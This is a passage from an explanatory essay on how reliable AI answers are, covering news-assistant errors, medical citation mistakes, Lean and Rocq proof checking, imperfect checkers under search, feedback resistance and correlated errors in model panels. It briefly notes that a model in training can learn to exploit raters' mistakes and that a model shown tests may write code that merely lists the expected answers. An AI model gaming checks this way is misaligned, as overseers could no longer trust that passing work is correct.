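In other cases the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from the information it had. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

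The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's set of answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones. Assistants hardly ever declined to answer, and refusals fell from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% across all the broadcasters in the second.

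### Assistants in 2026

More recent tests are more encouraging. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published a test of six chatbots and four search engines, using 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that all six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

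In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it less often than ordinary search results did, even though a search counted as a failure only if all the relevant links on the first page gave false information. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links did.

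The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines listed them. This suggests that the chatbots did better because they treated the sources more cautiously, not because they found better ones. When NPR asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, for example, ChatGPT warned that the number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, and the test indeed doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong about everyday matters.

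Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better answer if the user asks it to look at the evidence again. This is an experienced user's impression rather than an experimental result. Asking for another look at the evidence also differs from the reviews Huang and colleagues tested, because a chatbot with web access can find new information on the second attempt.

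For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 everyday questions each day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were often accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive topics such as asylum support. The most troubling errors concerned facts that had changed. TRT Haber reports that on September 15 DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several models also gave the right date for England's last major football trophy on some days and the wrong one on others.

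Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, wants models to check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. That would help a model name the current prime minister, but it wouldn't prevent a subtraction error like Gemini's.

### Medical references

The clearest improvement is that models with web search rarely invent references. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a preprint that Shin and colleagues posted on medRxiv. They had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 reviews on cardiology topics, with web search on, and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, a database of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Invented references made up only 0.6% of these problems, or about 15 references at most.

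In 77% of the problem cases, the reference gave a real PubMed number that belonged to a different article. Yesil Science takes this to mean that models cite real papers for claims the papers never made. The figures don't quite show that, because a reference could name the right article and give the wrong number, which would be a clerical error. A reference with the right number could also fail to support the sentence it follows.

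In a sample of references that experts had judged, an automated check based on a language model found 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged only about 3 of the 208 sound ones. Passing the check multiplies the odds that a reference is sound by about 31. Yesil Science concludes that models with search can't be relied on to correct their own sources, but this result suggests that a model may do much better when its specific job is to check references.

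Such checks catch only the errors they test for. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared six AI systems that write medical research papers and found that between 2.9% and 36.8% of citations were hallucinated, depending on the system. Adding a step to check and repair citations raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. But a reviewer on PREreview, a site for commenting on preprints, objected that this step confirmed only that the replacement papers existed, not that they were relevant. A system could therefore pass by replacing an invented paper with an irrelevant real one.

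Meanwhile, invented references are becoming more common in published papers. Maxim Topaz and colleagues found that one in 277 papers indexed in PubMed in early 2026 had at least one invented reference, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). This is consistent with the improvement in models, because far more researchers now write with AI, some of them presumably without search, and papers take months to appear. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* adds that paper mills, which sell fake research, and changes in which journals the database covers may also have contributed.

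### Good explanations and successful actions

Sources can also be measurements that a model reads while it works. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested whether models that explain such measurements correctly also act on them successfully. In each round, the main model, Claude Opus 4.5, read measurements, proposed a cause for slow progress, chose a change and received the result. An explanation counted as grounded if the measurements then changed as it had predicted. This meaning is close to evidential grounding and unrelated to sensory grounding.

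The first task was to make ten small programs run faster. The available measurements, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory, showed only indirectly what the hardware was doing. The second task was to tune the training of one small image-recognition network, where the model received direct evidence of whether training was going well. The last column of the table gives the range of overlap that the two rates allow.

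| Task | Action improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements | Both together (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% | 13% to 41% |
| Tuning a network | 60% | 90% | 50% to 60% |

In one case, the model proposed speeding up a program by reducing failed memory lookups. The program became about 1% faster, but the rate of failed lookups stayed at 22%, so something else must have made it faster. In the tuning task, the model correctly blamed a new training method for making progress unstable, but its remedy failed, and the network's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

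Chacón Sartori concludes that explanation and success "invert": when a model can observe little, it acts well but explains badly, and when it can observe a lot, it explains well but acts badly. Its explanations sound equally coherent in both cases, so coherence doesn't indicate whether an explanation is correct or whether the action will succeed. The paper therefore proposes that understanding requires a third condition, which philosophers call basing. The action must succeed because of the correct explanation, much as a derived claim must come from its source.

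The examples show that a model can succeed for a reason other than the one it gives. The claim of an inversion has much weaker support, because the two rates don't show how often a good explanation and a successful action occurred together. In the tuning task, every successful action may have come with a correct explanation, which would make explanation and success closely linked. Testing for basing would require comparing success rates after right and wrong explanations, or changing the explanation to see whether the action changed.

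The paper didn't measure coherence either. The required output format made the model lay out its reasoning in the same structured way every time, and Chacón Sartori treats coherence as constant. The experiment therefore can't show whether more coherent explanations are more or less reliable.

The tuning results appear to rest on only ten rounds with one network, and the two tasks differed in much more than what the model could observe. One offered 12 possible changes and the other 24, for example, and advice on speeding up programs is older and more settled. Chacón Sartori acknowledges these differences and doesn't claim that observability caused the pattern. A correct explanation could also look wrong if the processor improved in a way that nobody measured.

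The success rate is uncertain too. A further experiment on the programs varied how many earlier rounds the model could see. The average success rate peaked at 33%, compared with 72% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Chacón Sartori answers the objection that there are only two tasks by arguing that one counterexample refutes a universal claim. That works against the claim that coherent explanations are always reliable. But most users need to know how often such explanations are reliable, and these experiments can't measure that. Still, a programmer who applied the change from the memory example to another program to reduce failed lookups would have no good reason to expect it to work.

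## How far do tests, proof checkers and experiments reach?

When Claude Opus 4.5 gave the wrong reason for expecting a program to run faster, timing the program still showed whether it did. An outside check like this tests the result, however convincing the explanation sounds. Software tests and proof checkers are the strictest such checks, and several of the best-known AI results of 2026 depend on them. But they cover only what somebody has specified, and models don't always use the results well.

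### One failing test

Suppose a programmer wants a function that gives the number of days in a year, and writes three tests. The function should return 365 for 2023, 366 for 2024 and 365 for 1900. A model proposes this:

```
def days(year):
    return 366 if year % 4 == 0 else 365
```

Here `year % 4` is the remainder after dividing the year by 4. A computer runs the tests. The first two pass, but the third fails with the message "1900: expected 365, got 366". The message goes into the model's input, and the model retrieves the rule that century years are an exception and changes the condition to `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`. All three tests then pass.

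The tests gave a reliable sign that something was wrong, which models usually lack when they review their own work, and showed which year failed. Stopping once every test passes also protects a working program from further revision, as the answer key protected correct answers in Huang and colleagues' study. Users rarely have an answer key, but a programmer can write tests like these without having a correct program, because the length of each of the three years is easy to look up.

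The function is still wrong, though. It gives 365 days for 2000, which had 366, because every fourth century year is a leap year after all. The three tests run every line and make each condition come out both true and false, so common measures of test coverage would give them full marks. The mistake affects one year in 400, and even 100 tests with randomly chosen years would probably miss it:

chance of missing it = (1 − 1/400)^100 ≈ 78%

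Tests can also miss flaws in real software. Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in CGIF, a GIF library, that only a very specific sequence of operations triggers. Anthropic said that tests could miss it even if they covered every line and branch (The Hacker News, *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries*, 2026).

Programmers can catch more bugs by testing general properties instead of single answers. For example, any 400 consecutive years should contain 97 leap years, and the faulty function counts only 96. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had a model infer such properties from code and test them, which uncovered bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy. But this method catches a bug only if a person or model thinks of a property that the bug violates.

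### Tools and planners

In CRITIC, a 2023 method by Zhibin Gou and colleagues, a model drafts an answer, checks it with a tool, critiques it using the tool's output and then revises it. The tool might be a search engine for a factual question or a code interpreter for a calculation. Gou and colleagues found that the improvement depended heavily on the tools, which fits the poor results others got when models reviewed their answers without them.

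LLM-Modulo, a planning framework that Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, pairs a language model with outside critics. The model suggests a plan, such as an order for stacking blocks. One critic might check that each action is possible when its turn comes, and another that the plan reaches the goal. A controller collects their feedback into a new prompt, and the system releases a plan only when all the critics that check correctness accept it. If those critics are reliable, every released plan is valid, but the model may never produce one that they accept.

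A similar loop works for mathematical proofs. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) describes Baldur, a system that wrote whole proofs about software. When a proof checker rejected a proof, Baldur gave the failed proof and the error message back to its model. Baldur and another tool, Thor, together succeeded nearly 66% of the time.

### Why nobody has to trust the author

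A test covers one input, but a proof can cover all of them. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are programs that check proofs written in a formal language. Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2m and 2n. The author then has to supply a whole number k for which

2m + 2n = 2k

Lean accepts the proof if a model offers k = m + n, because each step follows from the rules of arithmetic, but rejects it if the model offers k = m × n, because no valid steps lead from one side to the other. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof, or on how sure either sounds. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers proofs one of the best uses for language models. A hallucinated proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model must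 try again.

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks proofs. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so they can run the same proof through more than one, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. This matters when nobody can read the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and had "full confidence" in the result a day later. Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, written in a system similar to Lean and a landmark at the time, takes up about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

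People still have to check a few things themselves. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and anything that depends on it is unproved. An author can also add axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Above all, someone has to read the theorem's statement and decide whether it means what its title claims. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistake in the statement produces no error message, because the theorem is still true but is about something else.

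This reading is manageable for some theorems. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to about 13 million lines, but the theorem fits in a sentence. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a program confirmed that the statement it proves matches the one in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library.

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations shows why the exact wording matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that publishing a Lean version removed the need to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. The theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and would stay at rest without an outside force, so the theorem has to include one. It resolves the prize problem as officially worded, but someone who remembers only that "Navier–Stokes blows up" might wrongly apply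 it to fluids with no outside force.

The checker can also fail. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that in the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. That is a good reason to check important proofs with separately written kernels.

### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

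3-SAT is the version of the satisfiability problem in which each condition mentions at most three variables, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi helped to propose in 1999, says that there is some constant δ above zero for which every algorithm needs at least

2^(δn) steps

on the hardest 3-SAT problems with n variables, once n is large. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, that refutes the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the week's big news in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes what the paper proves. For any fixed limit on the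 length of the conditions, the algorithm counts all the solutions exactly, in less than exponential time and with a modest amount of memory.

The running time is roughly exp(n/√log n), according to Aaronson (2026). The divisor √log n grows without limit, so the exponent eventually falls below δn for any positive δ. But the divisor grows very slowly, and doubles only when n rises to its fourth power, for example from a thousand variables to a trillion. This running time is enough to refute a hypothesis about all large n, but we can infer little from it about how quickly anyone can solve problems of a practical size. It also leaves P versus NP open, because it is still far from polynomial.

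Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean checked a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the one in the paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, so nobody needs to trust OpenAI or its model on that point. Anyone who wants to use the faster time has to check that part of the paper in the ordinary way.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to lead an independent review of the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but wrote that their involvement shouldn't count as certification. Lean had already confirmed the theorem, but it can accept a proof that teaches readers very little, so explaining the result may be the more useful part of their work.

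### Security proofs for 123 libraries

Programmers often look for security flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can't try every input. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible eight-byte inputs, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this with seL4, an operating-system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. Claude started from small test programs that developers had already written for fuzzing, and turned them into mathematical specifications. A typical one has the form

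for every input of at most N bytes, the test program does not crash with a memory error

Rocq then checked the proofs. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, they cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library. The proofs are about the machine code that the compiler produces from the programmer's text, so the compiler can't introduce errors afterwards.

The work uncovered errors that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired some libraries before proving them safe, so those guarantees apply only to the repaired versions, not to copies already in use.

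An image decoder that turned every photograph upside down could pass, because the specification covers only memory errors. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V chips and running in a simplified model of Linux. Most laptops and phones use other chips, which need different machine code. Within those limits, the proofs are much stronger evidence than any amount of fuzzing.

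### Meeting the wrong specification

A proof would not have caught the error in the leap-year function if the programmer had made the same mistake as the model. Suppose the specification is that a year has 366 days exactly when it is divisible by 4 but not by 100. The second draft meets this for every year, and Lean would accept a proof of it. A specification can also leave something out. If a sorting program only has to return numbers in ascending order, it can meet the specification by returning an empty list every time.

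Mathematicians have agreed on most of their definitions, but somebody has to write down how each new piece of software should behave. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using the software. Claude can draft specifications, as it did for a cryptographic protocol in Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, but people then have to check by hand that the drafts match what was intended.

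An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much it helps to know the right rule. Researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on older versions of four software projects containing 21 known logic bugs. A logic bug makes a program break a rule it should follow, though the program may not crash. To find a bug, the model had to supply an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. Help Net Security reported the results in *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

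| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the broken rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Writing informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which analyses many inputs at once | 0 | 13, of which the analysis engine confirmed 2 |

Providing the rule was a big hint, because it showed both how the program should behave and which rule it broke. Still, the hint nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found, so much of the difficulty was working out what to check. Newer models had also memorized many of the older bugs during training. That could have raised the scores in the middle column, in which case the rule helped even more than the table suggests.

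A proof can also be about the wrong thing. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about the rules a blockchain uses to ensure that accounts can pay their fees. The proof first covered only a mathematical model of those rules, and the company later proved that the actual program matched the model. The early proof was still useful because it exposed a design mistake before anyone had written the program.

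Verified code also runs on top of other software. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, which the zlib proof did not cover. For one of its own projects, the Ethereum Foundation openly lists the assumptions its proofs rely on, including the official description of the processor, the tools that translate code into Lean, and the theorem statements.

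### Searching for the checker's mistakes

Most checks are less strict than Lean, and their mistakes matter more the harder a model searches. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, so passing multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 100. If half of a model's answers are right, about 99% of those that pass are right. But if a problem is so hard that only one answer in 1,000 is right, about ten wrong answers will pass for every right one. A model that stops at the first accepted answer will then usually stop at a wrong one.

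Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse a system that produces N candidates and keeps the one its checker scores highest. Let P be the checker's score and G the candidate's true quality, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a bell curve and their correlation is ρ, then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is noise unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest P tells us nothing about Z, which therefore averages 0 among the winners. That leaves

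expected quality of the winner = ρ × expected highest score among the N candidates

With 4,096 candidates, the highest score is about 3.6 standard deviations above average. A perfect checker, whose scores have a correlation of 1 with quality, gains all of that. A checker with a correlation of 0.5 should gain half, and in the simulation it gained 50.2%. A perfect checker would reach that same quality, 1.8 standard deviations above average, with only about 18 candidates, so the weaker checker needs more than 200 times as many.

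In this model, an imperfect checker's mistakes are random, so they waste effort but never make the result worse. Real checkers have systematic weaknesses, and a long search can find them. Reddy and Karmakar also had a program search for short sequences of arithmetic operations that turned certain inputs into the right outputs. One checker ran each candidate, while another had learned to predict quality from surface features, such as which operations appeared next to each other. With 2,048 candidates, the programs chosen by running them were right on 83% of the inputs. Those chosen by surface features were right on 10%, down from a peak at around 512 candidates, although the checker's scores kept rising.

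In a larger version of the task, quality levelled off instead of falling, and a checker with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of what a perfect one did. On real Python exercises, a language model's ratings had a correlation of just 0.12 with the test results but achieved 74% of what a perfect checker did, because the model was good at picking out the best programs even though it rated the others inaccurately. The figure of one half, though exact for the bell-curve model, is therefore a poor guide to real checkers.

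The Python experiments showed the same tendency in a milder form. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated programs without running them. With two candidates to choose from, it achieved 84% of what choosing by actual tests would have, and with 32 it achieved 73%. The decline for a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was small enough to be due to chance. The candidates were ordinary attempts to solve the exercises, with no deception involved, but some happened to look much better than they were.

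Tests are imperfect checkers too. A program that only lists the right answers for 2023, 2024 and 1900 would pass all three leap-year tests. A model that sees the tests and gets enough attempts may write a similar program.

### When good feedback isn't enough

Getting a reliable verdict is difficult, but a model also has to act on it, and outside comments clearly help with that. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large and a small model revised flawed replies with or without a user's comment on what was wrong. On naturally occurring flaws, the comment raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. The evaluation checked whether the model had fixed the problem the user raised, so a model that never saw the comment may sometimes have fixed a different flaw and received no credit.

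In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked how close good feedback brings a model to a perfect score. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, along with a full solution if there was one, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model had up to ten chances to correct each wrong answer and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

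The five models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, improved quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. Jiang and colleagues estimated the score each model would have reached if it had used all the sound feedback. Even the best models fell short of that estimate, by 15 to 25 percentage points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 3 to 8 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is between four and eight problems.

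More detailed feedback did help. With it, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But when o4-mini classified the errors that the two Claude models never fixed, it attributed at most 31% of them on any test to poor feedback, and most of the rest to what Jiang and colleagues call feedback resistance. People who checked a sample agreed with its labels 96% of the time.

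"Resistance" implies that the model could have used the comment, which isn't always clear. On a trivia question, an accurate comment that withholds the answer can be useless to a model that never learned it. Multiple-choice questions are better evidence of resistance, because someone told that option A is wrong can try B, then C, and will soon run out of wrong options. Jiang and colleagues found that models often went back instead to the same one or two choices, even after being told these were wrong.

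A simple remedy was to generate 25 new answers, discard any the model had already tried and pick one of the rest. This raised scores, but not to the level the feedback should have allowed. The researchers found no link between these failures and the model's initial confidence, the popularity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, and the cause is still unknown. These models date from early 2025 or before, and Wu and Raghunathan have since shown that training can make a model better at using comments.

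### Slow checks and missing ones

A model can run the leap-year tests a thousand times in a minute, but ten successive two-year medical trials take twenty years. Many other tasks, such as planning a company's strategy or writing a history, never get a clear verdict. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

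Training probably explains part of this gap. When a program can check the answers, developers can cheaply reward a model millions of times. Otherwise they rely on human raters or other models, and the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes. The difficulty of checking some answers also makes the gap hard to measure. Improvement in solving equations shows up in a score at once, while improvement in strategic advice might go unnoticed for years.

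One proposal is to use a fast, imperfect checker and occasionally correct it with true results, which are slower to get. Reddy and Karmakar tried this with their small programs, retraining the surface-feature checker on the true results of the candidates it had rated highest. Retraining on 150 of these results improved it more than retraining on 1,500 results for random programs, because its mistakes did the most damage among the highest-rated candidates. The advantage disappeared on real Python code, probably because the checker was so poor to begin with that the programs it rated highest were no more informative than random ones.

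How the judge receives the results also matters. Showing Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of its past misjudgements made its ratings less accurate, but training a small separate model to adjust the ratings using the real results cut the error by 59%. In all these experiments, a computer could supply the real result immediately. In a medical trial, the judge's ratings would have to guide years of work before the first correction arrived.

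Many tasks combine parts that are easy to check with parts that aren't. A search can show whether the cases cited in a legal brief exist, but even the judge's ruling won't show whether the brief made the best argument available, because the judge never sees the arguments the lawyer left out.

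## Does a second person or a second model catch what the first missed?

When no test or proof checker can settle a question, people often ask for a second opinion. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers looked up the cases that LoDuca had not checked. Chatbot users now do something similar when they show one model's answer to another. How much this helps depends on how well the second person or model judges the answer, and on whether they make the same mistakes as the first.

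### When agreement is evidence

Suppose two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). When they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84%

If the second person always copies the first, they always agree, and the answer is still only 70% likely to be right. If the second person copies half the time and judges independently otherwise, an answer they agree on is about 75% likely to be right.

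Agreement can be stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. Suppose one of a hundred people committed a burglary. Two witnesses each name the right person 10% of the time, and otherwise pick at random from the other 99. If they name the same person, they are right about 55% of the time, because they would rarely pick the same innocent person. But if each witness is right only 1% of the time, which is no better than guessing at random, the person they agree on is only 1% likely to be guilty.

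Some philosophers have held that beliefs are more likely to be true if they fit together well. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), examined this idea using probability models of witnesses. Coherence supports truth only if the sources are independent and each has some credibility of its own. Even then, no general measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more probable. The excerpt that ChatGPT wrote for *Varghese* fitted its earlier description of the case, but the two were not independent because ChatGPT had written both.

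### Arguing in groups

In one version of the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. According to Sperber and Mercier's *Reasoning as a social competence*, only about 10% of people get this right.

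David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the task to students, either alone or in groups of five or six. 9% of the individuals and 75% of the groups solved it. The difference was smaller but still large in later studies by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu (2007), where 9% of individuals and 50% of groups solved it, and by Mercier and colleagues (2016), where 20% of individuals and 63% of groups did.

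Voting can't explain this. If each of six people has a 9% chance of finding the answer, a majority will find it in fewer than one group in a thousand. Even if every group adopted the right answer whenever one member had it, only about 43% would succeed. Some groups therefore probably worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. It helps that the answer is easy to demonstrate, since anyone told that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule can check it.

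The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argued in 2011 that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. If so, it makes sense for people to judge their own reasons leniently, because others will test them, and to judge other people's reasons more strictly. This would explain why people who reflect alone so often find support for what they already think.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by having participants give arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then evaluate arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's. One of those arguments was their own. More than half of the participants who didn't notice this rejected it, and they were more likely to do so if their original answer had been wrong, so they weren't just disagreeing for the sake of it.

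However, about half of all participants did notice, according to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. These participants tended to be the better reasoners, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The result may therefore partly describe people who had paid little attention to their own answers.

Moshman acknowledges that groups can also be less rational than their members. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They gave the actors' answer about a third of the time, although people judging alone were almost never wrong. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked students to estimate facts about Switzerland. Students who saw others' estimates became more confident and their own estimates grew more alike, but the group did not become more accurate. In both experiments,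 people learned others' answers but not their reasons, so they had little to go on except how many people agreed.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong and vote independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Developers who use panels of models hope that models from different companies are independent enough for a similar result.

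In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as right. The models were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 72.0%. In a simulation where the same models made their mistakes independently, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

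Kohli also estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. With k for the number of models and φ for the average correlation between their errors,

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The correlation was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If they had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

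Some of these shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, it was worth 2.0. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That comparison favours people because the right answer was defined as whatever most people said, so mistakes shared by most people were not counted.

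Larger comparisons also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

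Errors coincided more often when both models were accurate, even if the models came from different developers. This is partly expected, because strong models mostly fail on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. But it also means a second opinion may become less independent as models improve.

Using models from different developers seems to help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, but in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), related models agreed on wrong answers 42.0% of the time and unrelated ones 43.9%. The most closely correlated pair in Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. In an exploratory check, Ding (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 2026) also found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models confidently gave the same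 wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though questions that only one model missed may inflate that figure. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. The paper concludes that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the average model scored 74.6% and the vote beat eleven of the fifteen, so a lawyer with no test results would do better to poll them all than to pick one at random.

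The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively "know" the answers. But if fifteen people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the figure is not evidence of knowledge.

Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, weaker models scored too high because the key contained some of the same mistakes they made. Stronger models scored too low because they lost marks on questions where the key was wrong.

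### Voting and debate

In a debate between models, each one answers, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and may revise its own answer. After a few rounds, a program usually takes a majority vote. A debate can therefore improve on a single answer because of the discussion, or only because of the vote.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven tests, using five copies of one small model at a time. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a simple vote on the copies' first answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting also took less computation, since each copy answered only once.

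Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent keeps a tally of support for every answer. Suppose an agent's tally is 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then sees an answer from another agent with the same tally and adds a point for that answer. There is a 60% chance that the tally becomes 4 to 2, and a 40% chance that it becomes 3 to 3. The agent's average chance of being right is then

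0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is what it was before. More rounds don't change this average. By contrast, a majority of five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time will be right 68% of the time.

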